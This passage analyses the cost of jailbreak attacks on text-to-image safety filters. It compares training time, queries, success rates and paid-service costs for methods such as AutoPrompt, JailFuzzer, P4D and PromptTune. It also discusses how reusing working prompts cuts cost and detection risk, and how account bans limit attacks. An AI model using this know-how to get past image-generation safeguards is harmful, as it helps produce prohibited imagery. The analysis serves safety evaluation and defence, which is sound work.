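Liu and colleagues say that AutoPrompt generates adversarial prompts "nearly three orders of magnitude faster" than earlier methods. The claim covers only the time to write prompts after training. Averaged over four safeguards, AutoPrompt took 41 seconds, presumably for all 200 test prompts, while Ring-A-Bell took 27.5 hours and P4D took 76.5 hours. These times make AutoPrompt about 2,400 times faster than Ring-A-Bell and 6,700 times faster than P4D, which is more than the claimed speedup.

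AutoPrompt took 13.5 hours to train. When Liu and colleagues include that time, AutoPrompt is still the fastest method, but only 2.0 times as fast as Ring-A-Bell, 2.4 times as fast as UnlearnDiffAtk and 5.7 times as fast as P4D.

Most of the training time must go on images. In its beam search, AutoPrompt scores 12 candidates for the first of 15 tokens and 48 for each of the other 14 (12 continuations of four partial suffixes). Every candidate needs an image, so one suffix takes

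12 + 14 × 48 = 684 images.

One pass over the 100 training prompts therefore takes 68,400 images. Liu and colleagues report 33 minutes per batch of four prompts, so 25 batches would take 13.75 hours, close to the reported 13.5. Each image would then take about 0.7 seconds, including the language model's time. That is fast for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a single GPU, so they may have used several GPUs or fewer denoising steps.

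The 41 seconds can't include testing the prompts, which takes three images for each of 200 prompts, or about seven minutes at the same speed. With seven minutes added to every method, AutoPrompt is about 210 to 580 times faster than the others after training. This is the fairer comparison for an auditor, who needs to know whether the prompts work.

### Training once or searching each time

Training a generator saves time only if it is then used on enough prompts. Using the times from Liu and colleagues, the 13.5 hours of training for AutoPrompt takes as long as running P4D on 36 prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk on 82 or Ring-A-Bell on 99. The test set had 200 prompts, so AutoPrompt took less time overall, even with training included.

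The time per successful prompt favours it more. The table uses the average success rates for nudity over the same four safeguards.

| Method | Time for 200 prompts | Average success rate | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 27.5 hours | 1.5% | 9.2 hours |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 33.0 hours | 22.5% | 44 minutes |
| P4D | 76.5 hours | 38.8% | 59 minutes |
| AutoPrompt, including training | 13.5 hours | 49.8% | 8 minutes |

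The word filter in this test lowers the success rates of the three earlier methods, which makes each of their successes appear to take more time. P4D's success rate combines results from two versions of the method, and the paper doesn't specify whether its time covers both.

The calculation changes if queries are the scarce resource. JailFuzzer uses 15.3 queries per request, so AutoPrompt's 68,400 images would be enough for about 4,500 JailFuzzer requests. Searches that use only the encoder generate no images, so AutoPrompt always uses more than they do. Training a generator therefore makes sense for a developer who runs the model locally and wants thousands of test prompts, but rarely for an outsider who pays per image.

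PromptTune, by Jiang and colleagues, needs even more queries up front. It asks a language model for two rewrites of each of 66,000 unsafe prompts, sends all 132,000 to the target, and fine-tunes the language model on the better rewrites. After that, it needs no queries to write a prompt for a new request. Jiang and colleagues reduced the computation by using SDXL-Turbo, which needs only four denoising steps per image. ICER's tests used 25 steps instead of the usual 50 for the same reason. Because the number of steps varies, the number of images is only a rough measure of computation.

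Training also has to be repeated for each kind of content. Liu and colleagues tested their nudity and violence generators on three other categories. For illegal activity, these succeeded 12% and 14% of the time, compared with 25% for a generator trained on that category. The gap for self-harm was similar. For shocking images, the nudity generator succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 38% for one trained on that category. Covering five categories and four safeguards would take 20 generators, or about 270 hours of training at the average rate.

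### What a paid service adds

Prices differ between services, change often, and usually depend on image size and quality. As an illustration, the table assumes four US cents per image and a limit of ten images per minute. Both columns scale in proportion. Only the JailFuzzer row describes a search that researchers ran on a commercial service.

| Search | Queries | Cost at 4 cents | Time at 10 per minute |
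|---|---|---|---|
| JailFuzzer, 100 requests on DALL·E 3 | 1,526 | $61 | 2.5 hours |
| DiffZOO, one request that never succeeds | 1,968 | $79 | 3.3 hours |
| ICER, 466 nudity requests, one image per prompt | 10,000 | $400 | 17 hours |
| AutoPrompt, training one generator | 68,400 | $2,736 | 4.8 days |
| PromptTune, collecting its training data | 132,000 | $5,280 | 9.2 days |

These sums are small for a company, and the first is small for an individual. The cost of running DiffZOO depends heavily on where the target model runs. If a rented graphics card costs a dollar an hour, DiffZOO's average search costs about 40 cents on a local model, while a failed search through the paid service costs about 200 times as much. The failed search could cost less if the service doesn't charge for refused requests.

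Expense and limited access already restrict how much researchers test. Dong and colleagues tested only half of their forbidden requests on DALL·E 3 to save money. Dang and colleagues ran only a small test on open-source stand-ins for online services, which they attribute to network delays and query limits.

An attacker can lower the cost per image by reusing a prompt that works. JailFuzzer's successful prompts on DALL·E 3 worked 67.65% of the time when Dong and colleagues reused them. At that rate, the first image takes about 15 queries and each further one about 1.5, so 100 images from one prompt would take about 162 queries, or $6.50. Yang and colleagues point out that reuse also lowers the risk of detection, because the attacker doesn't have to keep probing the service. If the service blocks the prompt, the attacker has to pay for another search.

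Account bans can also limit an attack, and money doesn't directly remove them. Suppose each JailFuzzer query on DALL·E 3 has a 1 in 15.3 chance of success and each failure is a refusal. If the service suspends an account at the fifth refusal, the chance of a success before then is 1 − (1 − 1/15.3)⁵, or about 29%. The real chance would be higher, because some failed queries return a harmless image instead of a refusal. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking users who repeatedly trigger the filter, but note that this doesn't fix the model's underlying weakness.

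Bans also make imperfect defences more useful. Dong and colleagues tested three versions of SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to copies of a prompt and combines the results. JailFuzzer still got past Stable Diffusion's checker for 88% to 94% of requests, but it needed an average of 11.6 to 13.7 queries instead of 7.0. The extra queries would matter little to an attacker with no query limit, but one who loses the account after a few refusals would fail much more often.
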